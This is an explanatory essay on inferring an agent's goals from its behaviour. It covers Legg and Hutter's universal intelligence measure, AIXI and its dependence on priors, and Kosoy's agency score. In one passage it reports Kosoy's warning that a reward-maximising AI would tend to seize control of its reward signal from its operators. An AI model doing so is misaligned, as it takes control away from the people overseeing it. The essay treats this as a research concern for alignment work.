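# Measuring agency to infer an agent's utility function

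## What does it mean to infer a goal from behavior?

To infer a goal from behavior is to work out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve by watching what it does, without asking it or examining its internal workings. People do this all the time, but it is harder to do mathematically. Economists infer preferences from choices, and machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behavior. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), has proposed scoring a system against a goal by how rarely a random system would do as well, then looking for a simple goal on which the system scores highly.

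*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an overview of this research program, describes two uses for such a theory. One is learning human values by treating humans as agents and inferring what they want. The other is studying agents that nobody designed, which may arise through evolution or inside a machine-learning system during training.

### Policies, environments and utility

Suppose a greenhouse controller receives a reading every hour, "cold" or "warm", and either runs the heater or leaves it idle. Its history is the record of all its readings and actions so far. A policy (π) is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy this way. By this definition, a thermostat, a chess program and a person all have policies.

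The environment is a rule that sets the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. For example, the next reading might be warm with probability 0.9 after an hour of heating and 0.2 after an idle hour. Someone unsure which environment the controller faces can assign probabilities to several candidates, and this distribution is the environment prior (ζ).

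A reward is a number attached to each step, here 1 for a warm reading and 0 for a cold one. A utility function (U) attaches one number to the whole course of events. The usual way to get from rewards to utility is to add them up with discounting, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

U = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the first hour's reward, r₂ the second's, and so on. The factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over everything that might happen, weighted by the probabilities in ζ.

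A controller that always heats has a 0.9 chance of a warm reading every hour, so its expected utility is 0.9. One that never heats gets 0.2. A third controller starts from a cold reading and heats only after cold readings. Its chance of a warm reading is 0.9 in the first hour, 0.27 in the second and 0.711 in the third. With γ = ½, its expected utility is two thirds. Always heating is the optimal policy for this utility function, since no other policy has a higher expected utility.

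To infer a goal, an observer works backwards from a policy to determine whether it pursues a goal and, if so, which one. The answer is ambiguous even in the greenhouse example. The controller that always heats may have the goal of keeping the greenhouse warm or of burning fuel, or it may have a stuck relay and no goal at all. The controller that heats only after cold readings may be pursuing warmth badly, or it may be perfectly pursuing a different goal, which is to keep the greenhouse warm without ever heating it when it is already warm.

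### Why optimality alone says nothing

Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, so we can't identify goal-directed policies by testing whether such a pair exists. The test seems reasonable because theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage show that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

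Suppose the greenhouse relay is broken and clicks on and off in a jumbled sequence: heat, idle, idle, heat, idle, heat, heat, and so on. Define a utility function that equals 1 if every action matches this sequence and 0 otherwise. The broken controller gets the maximum utility of 1 whatever the weather, so it is optimal under any prior. This is the contrived utility function, which rewards only acting exactly as the observed policy does, and one can be constructed for any policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

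Leike and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a suitable reward function exists for an AI system, at least in theory. They take H to be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends, and reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any optimal policy for that reward then stays inside H. But the argument doesn't depend on H being good. If H is instead the set of histories that a broken relay would produce, the relay is optimal too.

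The expected utility of a policy that acts at random is an average over the courses of action it might take, so the policy is optimal only if all of them are. A utility function can ensure this by equally rewarding every action the policy takes with positive probability, and no others. If the policy chooses uniformly among all actions, this function rewards them all equally, so every other policy is optimal too.

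One could forbid utility functions that depend on the whole history. Rewards that meet this restriction are called Markov rewards, and they are standard in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no such reward can express. For example, if the greenhouse controller alternates between heating and idling whatever the readings, it sometimes heats and sometimes idles after a cold reading. If the reward depends only on the latest reading and the action, any reward that makes this controller optimal must make both choices optimal, and then always heating after a cold reading is optimal too. So under this restriction, some policies can't be singled out as the only optimal one. The restriction does not fix the test, because a reward of 1 for everything is still a Markov reward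 and still makes every policy optimal. It also excludes goals that do concern history, such as keeping a promise.

Another way to cheat is to choose a prior that makes a given policy optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs such a prior, called a dogmatic prior, by mixing two environments. One is ordinary, and the other is identical until the agent departs from the policy, after which the reward is 0 forever, a state the paper calls hell. The mixture weights the environments in the ratio ε to 1, for some small ε, so the one with hell has a share of 1/(1 + ε). An agent that follows the policy sees the same things in both, so no evidence ever shifts the shares. Departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following the policy is worth more than ε, it is the only optimal choice.

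The same construction works for the controller that never heats. Its utility function still rewards warmth, and ε is 0.1. Its prior now gives about 91% to a world in which the boiler explodes when first lit and every later reading is cold. Lighting the boiler is therefore worth at most about 0.08 (the remaining 9% times 0.9), against 0.2 for staying idle. So a controller that sits in the cold is a perfect maximizer of warmth under this unusual prior, and since it never lights the boiler, it never gets evidence that the prior is wrong. Leike and Hutter's theorem requires a policy that some program can compute, and holds only while the policy's expected future reward stays above ε. Neither condition rules out much. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they prove a version that covers every policy.

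People have drawn different conclusions from this. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used it to reject an inference others had relied on, that a system is goal-directed if it maximizes a utility function. His argument, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents it, is that any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed. This seems plainly right. According to Kosoy, Armstrong and Mindermann went further and argued that ascribing a utility function from behavior alone is essentially impossible, but Kosoy disagrees. The constructions above show that optimality for *some* goal is too weak a condition for ascribing that goal to a system, but they leave open whether a stronger condition would be enough.

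### What a good explanation would add

The contrived utility function is useless for predicting what the broken relay will do next, because it is defined by the relay's jumbled behavior, which one would already need to know. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits or code can still predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. The goal of winning takes only a few words to state and applies to millions of positions.

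The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. In the passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, the predictor first works out what beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and the state of the parts, and the design stance, which predicts from knowledge of how the thing is meant to work. On Dennett's view, anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

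A utility function and a prior are natural stand-ins for desires and beliefs. Dennett's account lacks a measure of how much shorter the description "it wants to win" is than a list of moves, but algorithmic information theory provides one.

### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of ten thousand 1s, which is long but has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The digits of π look random, but their complexity is nearly as low. A short fixed program computes them once it is given the number of digits wanted, which takes 20 bits to specify for a million digits. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives another example of a long string with low complexity, "01" repeated a million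 times.

A record of fair coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Fewer than 2ᵐ programs have fewer than m bits, and each prints at most one string. Hence, as Grünwald and Vitányi show, fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. After a million fair tosses, the chance that some program saves more than 20 bits on the record is below one in a million.

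The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more generally on the reference machine, which is the universal computer whose programs we count. By the invariance theorem, switching between two reference machines changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. For example, someone can write a LISP program that translates and runs Java. Putting that translator in front of the shortest Java program for a string gives a LISP program for the same string, longer only by the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction.

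The constant can be large. A machine with *War and Peace* built into it might print the novel from a one-bit program. Kolmogorov thought such machines unreasonable. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes him supposing that the complexities given by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would leave the complexity of Tolstoy's text nearly well defined. This is an unproved expectation about which machines people would accept. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remove the arbitrariness from the choice of machine by letting computers emulate one another at random and weighting each by how often it came up, but he proved that no such stable weighting exists over all computers.

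When judging goals, complexity is most informative about large objects and large differences. The rule "heat after a cold reading" is so short that the difference between one machine and another could be larger than the rule's own complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi say that stating one string's complexity as a definite number is not very meaningful. K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. A program can find better and better upper bounds, but in general it can never tell whether the latest is close to the true value. In practice, people use the length of the string after compression with a program such as gzip as a rough substitute.

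The last piece is the simplicity prior, which turns complexity into probability. Bédard describes a monkey that types random bits into a computer until it has entered a complete program. The monkey types a particular 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution based on the same idea, and it gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. An object that needs 20 bits gets about a million times the weight of one that needs 40.

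In Ray Solomonoff's original version of the idea, the total weight was infinite, because a program followed by arbitrary further bits still counted as a program, so the same output was counted again and again. This can be fixed by requiring that no program be the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement, and their weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ add up to 1. Kraft proved that the weights of any such set add up to at most 1, however many programs it contains.

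A program can output a policy, a utility function or a prior, so the complexity of each can be measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A utility function that assigns high utility to warm readings takes a few lines of code. A utility function contrived to fit a relay that has clicked at random a million times must encode those clicks, which takes about a million bits.

After corresponding with Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, Kosoy asked whether a policy alone is enough to tell if behavior is goal-directed and what its goals are.

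## What does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure?

Answering Kosoy's question requires a way to score a policy from its behavior alone. Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and Kosoy's first work on the subject tried to fix it. Legg and Hutter surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers had meant by intelligence and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula that gives every policy a single number.

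### The formula

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a large set E. V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. A policy scores well if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, and simple environments count for more.

Goals enter the formula through the reward, a number the agent receives along with each observation. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and earns a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, it may be better to guess zero or two, so an agent that adjusts its guesses to past results can do well whether or not the coins are fair.

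Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They don't discount later rewards, because a discount factor of 0.95, for example, makes an agent look only about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed horizon some task needs a longer one.

E contains every environment of this kind that is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. These environments can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think that favoring simple explanations is part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong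 on an intelligence test. The weights add up to at most 1, by Kraft's result, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

The resulting rankings look sensible for simple agents. The chess computer Deep Blue plays chess superbly but scores very low because it fails in almost every other environment. It ranks below an agent that only records which action has yielded the best reward after each observation, because that agent can exploit some regularity in most environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, because much of the human brain specializes in handling input from human senses.

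### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, scores highest. It starts by giving each environment μ the probability 2^(−K(μ)) and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then considers every possible future interaction and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

AIXI scores highest because universal intelligence is a weighted sum of a policy's rewards across environments, which equals the policy's expected reward under a prior with those weights. The policy with the highest universal intelligence is therefore the optimal policy for that prior, as Jan Leike proves in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the terms used earlier, universal intelligence is expected utility with a prior ζ that favors simplicity and a utility function U equal to total reward.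 The main objections to the measure concern these two choices.

No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable. But Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can come as close to its score as one likes. A program can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. If k is large enough, discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

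The weights depend on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters the complexity of any object by at most a constant c. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so adding c bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2ᶜ. Ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits, at the low end of the difference Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines, by about 10³⁰. Since the weights add up to at most 1, one environment that gains this much can leave little weight for the rest.

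A small change in the environments' weights can reverse a ranking of policies. Suppose there are only two environments. The first is the greenhouse from before, with a reward for each warm reading. The second is the same greenhouse full of mushrooms that need the cold, with a reward for each cold reading instead. Always heating has a value of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while never heating has a value of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. A third policy tries both actions, then sticks with the one that earns more reward, and has a value of 0.7 in each environment.

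On machine A, the shortest program for the warm environment is 2 bits long and the one for the cold environment is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On machine B, the lengths are swapped.

| Policy | Reward, warm | Reward, cold | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Never heat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.206 |
| Learn which pays | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

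A three-bit difference moves the policy that always heats from first place to last. The learner comes second on both machines, behind a different specialist on each.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of reference machine can make the measure depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment μ and any small ε, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is half its expected reward in μ plus a nonnegative amount less than ε. Hibbard's machine outputs μ when it reads the one-bit program 1. It runs any ordinary program that has n + 1 zeros in front of it, and it never halts on a program with between one and n zeros before the first 1. So μ has a weight of ½, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 10 that is less than a thousandth, yet ordinary programs need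 only eleven extra zeros to run on the new machine. If μ is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

### Priors that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI can do almost as badly as possible, depending on which reference machine sets the weights. They work with discounted rewards and with universal priors, which give positive weight to every environment in a very broad class. Each reference machine yields such a prior.

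Their main tool is the dogmatic prior, under which any departure from a chosen computable policy π almost certainly leads to hell, where reward is zero forever. Mixing an environment with this penalty into any universal prior gives another universal prior. An AIXI agent that starts from it follows π as long as π's expected future reward stays above ε.

Suppose an agent must predict a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct guess, and that π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior built around π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. The prior deters AIXI from departing from π only if AIXI cares about future rewards. Hutter had proved that AIXI succeeds at this task if it considers only the next reward.

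The following results hold for any ε > 0. For any universal prior ζ, there is another prior ζ′ such that an AIXI that starts from ζ′ scores within ε of the lowest possible score under ζ. AIXI can also get a low score if the measure is changed instead of AIXI's prior. If the measure puts a weight of 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most ε, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal prior.

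For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies are optimal. Their machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. The number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable binary sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine can add only a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict those consequences, but its prior can leave it permanently wrong about the actions it avoids.

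This suggests making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, another exploring agent, comes to match the best achievable future reward, averaged over time, in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't change the measure, so the table above would stay the same.

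### Can the choice of prior be neutral?

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't require a prior to weight the environments, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets it. If another policy does better in one environment, there is always a different environment that rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the other's.

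Equal weights fare no better, as Hibbard showed for a finite version of the measure. In this version, environments are machines with a limited number of internal states, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. If an environment can never return to an earlier state, and the test lasts no more steps than the environment has states, then every agent has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because, for any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 0 there has a twin that gives 1 and is otherwise identical. The environment can be in that state only once, so the agent has no earlier experience that could distinguish the twins, and it acts the same way in both. Each possible reward is therefore equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does.

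Some bias is necessary, because learning helps only where the past is a guide to the future. That leaves open whether any one bias should be the standard. Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length so that no single environment dominates. Such environments tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, as the physical world often does. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but the resulting measure is no longer universal. Hibbard accepted that our definition of intelligence ultimately rests on intuitions we form in the physical world.

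Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for agents that cope with many kinds of environment. The learner in the greenhouse example illustrates why, since it has the same score on both machines. But the expectation is unproved, and it doesn't help compare narrow agents such as heater controllers.

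Leike and Hutter considered a stricter rule that would admit a machine only if it and an agreed reference machine can each emulate the other with a short program. This would exclude the indifference prior, since emulating the ordinary machine on the indifference prior's machine takes m extra bits. It would do little against dogmatic priors, because for ε = 0.001, emulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only ten bits. Emulation in the other direction takes a constant plus the complexity of π and ε, and a dogma such as "never light the boiler" takes very few bits to describe. Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine, and Müller's attempt to derive one failed.

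Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, blames the subjectivity on AIXI's design, which treats thinking as separate from the environment where the agent pursues its goals. Kosoy originally favored a very simple machine based on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for defining functions. Kosoy later proposed a different approach, a measure under which changing the machine shifts an agent's score by at most a constant number of bits.

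### Reward as the only goal

The choice of utility function raises a separate problem. Legg and Hutter concede that their agent's goal is in a sense fixed, because it always seeks reward. They don't think this is very limiting, since the environment can give reward for anything. Similarly, a dog that only wants treats can still learn many tricks.

Legg and Hutter's measure works for agents that want the reward. In 2025 Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, objected to any measure with a fixed utility function. Taylor argued that it would be a mistake to call a machine that single-mindedly makes paperclips stupid because it makes few staples. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly scores every agent on reward, whatever the agent's goal. A brilliant paperclip maker that ignores the reward signal collects reward only by accident, so it may score no better than an agent that acts at random.

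Leike and Hutter describe an agent, which they call AIXI's twin sister, that tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the same prior as AIXI and plans equally well, but it has the lowest score of all agents. They point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. A low score can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent or that it is competently pursuing something else, and an observer who wants to infer its goals needs to know which.

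Taylor suggested judging agents by how well they obtain things that are useful for almost any goal, such as energy. The paperclip maker and a staple maker would then both score well. But an agent that wants to die as soon as possible would score badly even if it pursued that goal skillfully, so this measure still mixes competence with the choice of goal.

Kosoy made a related complaint in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). Legg and Hutter had formalized reinforcement learning, while Kosoy wanted a measure for agents with arbitrary preferences. Kosoy also warned that a real AI system built to maximize a reward signal would tend to seize control of the signal from its operators. Legg and Hutter had noticed a version of this problem. An agent in full control of its own reward, they remarked, could give itself the maximum forever, and a more accurate framework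 would have a separate goal system to interpret events and issue the reward.

Kosoy's 2014 remedy was to connect the agent to a data store that holds a formula for its utility function, without specifying the store's contents. An agent would score well if it could pursue whatever goal it found there. This tests general competence without a reward signal, but only in agents that take their goals from the store, so a paperclip maker that never reads it would still score badly.

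In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI by replacing total reward with a utility function over whole histories, and they define a version of AIXI for each such function. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, the agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

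Their extension also has to deal with programs in AIXI's prior that stop making predictions partway through a history. One can read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter handle ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. The two readings can favor different policies. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because 1 is the smallest reward in this environment, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

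Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues against basing agency on reward maximization. Ortega proposes that purposeful behavior instead emerges when an agent learns compact explanations of how outcomes depend on its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter's approach gives an ideal agent for each utility function, but someone observing a greenhouse controller has a policy and needs to find the utility function. Comparing the policy's expected utility under different functions won't solve this because of what Kosoy, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, called the degeneracy problem. For some utility functions, very simple agents are optimal even though they do nothing we associate with intelligence, such as modeling the outside world. A high expected utility is therefore weak evidence of a goal until we know how easily other policies could have matched it.

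## How does Kosoy score a policy against a known utility function?

Kosoy measures how easily other policies could have matched a given one by working out the chance that a random policy does at least as well. The calculation needs a utility function U, an environment prior ζ and a baseline ξ, which is a probability distribution over policies. The agency score of a policy π is

g(π) = −log₂ Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)],

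where π′ is a random policy from ξ and E is expected utility under ζ. If one random policy in eight does at least as well as π, the probability is 1/8 and π scores 3 bits.

Because U is an input to the score, we can judge each agent by its own goal. Taylor's paperclip maker can score high on paperclips and low on staples. AIXI's twin sister, which gets less reward than any other agent, scores zero on reward because every policy does at least as well, but it scores very high on the opposite goal.

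### Ten turns

Suppose a toy car passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. U is the share of left turns. The car observes nothing on the way, so a deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) is a list of ten turns. There are 1,024 such lists, and ξ gives each the same probability.

Only one of the 1,024 lists has ten lefts, so the probability of doing that well is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. For nine lefts, ten lists do equally well and one does better. The probability is therefore 11/1,024, and the score is log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.54 bits.

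| Left turns | Lists that do at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 176 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck, so it doubles the average number of random lists someone would need to try to match the result. That average is 1,024 attempts for ten lefts, about 93 for nine and about six for seven.

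A score of one or two bits means little, because random policies often score that high. In this example, a random list scores about 1.1 bits on average. For any U, ζ and ξ, a random policy from ξ has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵏ of scoring k bits or more. Suppose the policies that score at least k had a total probability above 2⁻ᵏ under ξ. All of them do at least as well as the worst one, so the worst one would score less than k, which is a contradiction. A score of 20 bits or more therefore arises by chance less than once in a million draws.

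The score also depends on how much behavior it covers. A car that turns left at 550 of 1,000 junctions scores about 10.2 bits, slightly more than one that turns left at ten out of ten, because random turning is slightly less likely to produce at least 550 left turns in 1,000 than ten in ten.

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had defined a very similar quantity in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Given a ranking of all possible outcomes, he takes the share that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits.

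Kosoy's score applies the same formula to policies instead of outcomes, a connection Kosoy acknowledged when first proposing a measure of this kind. Yudkowsky had come close to this version in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which suggests asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans, given the plan's likely consequences and a utility function.

Ranking policies by expected utility keeps luck from affecting the score. Suppose someone buys one of 1,024 raffle tickets and wins. Winning had a default probability of 1/1,024, so the outcome counts as 10 bits of optimization. But if ξ picks the winning ticket at random, every policy has the same expected utility, so the winner's policy scores zero.

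Kosoy's score also answers an objection that a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised to Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first, although the two are equally easy to press. If ξ picks each button half the time, Kosoy's score is 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second.

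Comparing policies this way requires a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes. Another commenter on the same review considers five outcomes, from A (worst) to E (best), and two gambles. The first gives B with probability 0.3 and D with 0.7. The second gives A with probability 0.4 and E with 0.6. If the outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising the utility of E makes the second gamble better, and lowering it makes the first better, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same.

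Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as how surprised we would be by the result if there were no optimizer, and concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of one. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, if we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. The same applies to policies. Suppose the toy car either tosses a fair coin at each junction or has a steering program that goes left 99% of the time. Seven lefts in ten score 2.54 bits, but a car that tosses coins is about a thousand times as likely to produce that record, because the program would have had to fail three times. The score measures how good a policy is compared with random ones. To decide what produced the policy, we also have to consider how well each rival explanation predicts it.

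### Only the ranking of policies counts

Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant changes every policy's expected utility in the same way, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, the table above would not change if U counted left turns instead of measuring their share. A measure of agency should have this property, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem determines a utility function only up to such changes.

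Other proposals fail this test or pass it but have another flaw. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a formula by the alignment researcher John Wentworth under which doubling the utility function doubles the number of bits. It also tries measuring utility relative to the worst outcome. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change this measure, but adding a terrible outcome with a probability of zero can make the optimization power of any action arbitrarily low.

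More drastic changes to U can matter because they can change how policies compare when chance is involved. For example, a certain utility of 0.7 beats a 60% chance of 1. If we square the utilities, the gamble is still worth 0.6 and now beats the certain outcome, which is worth 0.49. In the car example, squaring U has no effect because nothing is left to chance. Since only the order of policies matters, their values don't have to be numbers. *PreDCA*, Kosoy's outline of an alignment protocol that uses the score, allows any values that can be ordered, such as lists of numbers in which later entries only break ties.

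The score depends only on how policies rank, so it ignores how much better one policy is than another. Suppose ten lefts are worth 1, and any other list is worth 0.001 per left turn. Nine lefts still score 6.54 bits, although that policy now gets less than 1% of the available utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* criticises Yudkowsky's measure for the same reason, and looks for a version that is sensitive to these margins and has no new defects, but does not find one. I think the loss is tolerable for inferring goals, because someone who tries hard to get ten lefts and slips once is still trying to get ten lefts. But a high agency score does not guarantee that an agent gets much of what it wants.

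A constant utility function gives every policy a score of zero, because all policies tie and a random one always does at least as well. This avoids one absurd result of the test of optimality, which counts every policy as a perfect maximizer when the reward is always 1.

### What the prior contributes

Changing the prior ζ can move a policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top. For example, we can score the greenhouse controller that never heats on warmth over ten hours, comparing it with all 1,024 possible sequences of heating and idling. Under the ordinary prior, every sequence does at least as well as never heating, so the controller scores zero. Under the dogmatic prior about the exploding boiler, every sequence that includes heating does worse, so the controller scores 10 bits.

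Each answer is correct under its own prior. A controller that believed the boiler would explode should leave it alone. With a fixed ζ, the score measures how well a policy serves U according to a particular set of beliefs, so an observer who assumes the wrong beliefs will misjudge the agent.

### What the baseline contributes

The baseline ξ determines which behavior counts as unremarkable. If ξ is uniform, the unremarkable car tosses a coin at every junction, and any regularity in its turns is a surprise. A car with jammed steering that always goes left then scores a million bits after a million junctions, though few people would call it a superb agent. Yudkowsky makes the point with a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without saying that it wants to land heads.

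A simplicity prior instead gives more weight to shorter programs, which limits how high a policy with a short program can score. Suppose that "always left" has a 5-bit program on our reference machine. That program alone has a weight of 1/32, so a policy drawn from the baseline has at least a 1/32 chance of doing as well as the jammed car. The car's score is at most 5 bits, whether it passes ten junctions or a million.

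The same reasoning bounds the score of any deterministic, computable policy π. A policy is always at least as good as itself, so the probability in the formula is at least π's own weight in the baseline, about 2 to the minus K(π), and the score can't be much higher than K(π). Any other policy that does at least as well sets a limit in the same way, and the simplest of them sets the tightest one. A policy can therefore score high only if it is complex and does better than every simple policy. The relay that has clicked at random a million times has a complexity of about a million bits, but it scores only a few bits on warmth because "always heat" is very simple and keeps the greenhouse warmer.

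Changing the reference machine that defines ξ affects these scores less than it affected universal intelligence. The weights can still change by a factor of up to 2ᶜ, but the logarithm turns this into a shift of at most c bits in any score, as long as ζ stays the same. That shift could still be the whole difference between a score of 5 bits and a score of 50 for "always left".

A baseline can also include some skill. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find them hard, and suggests this is one reason many say there has been no progress in AI. In the car example, suppose ξ turns left with probability 0.9 at each junction. Ten lefts then happen by chance 35% of the time and score 1.5 bits instead of 10. Such a baseline is reasonable for comparing good players with each other, but it would hide the skill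 they all share.

Yudkowsky's remarks on Deep Blue show how much the choice of baseline matters. The programmers built the chess computer once, but the machine has to find good moves in every game. With a baseline of random moves, the score reflects the machine's work, and each further win adds to it. With a simplicity prior, the score can't be much more than the length of Deep Blue's program, however many games it wins. It's probably far less, because a short program that searches every possible continuation would play at least as well given unlimited time. For this reason, Kosoy also considers versions that penalize computation.

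One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. For example, we need some way to know that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley. Kosoy's version makes this a little easier because ζ describes how often tacos follow from various actions, and ξ only has to describe what an agent might do. In a desert very few policies lead to a taco, so a policy that gets one scores high. But no fact about the world determines whether the random policies should be coin tossers, short programs or competent people, and the scores above differ by orders of magnitude depending on that choice.

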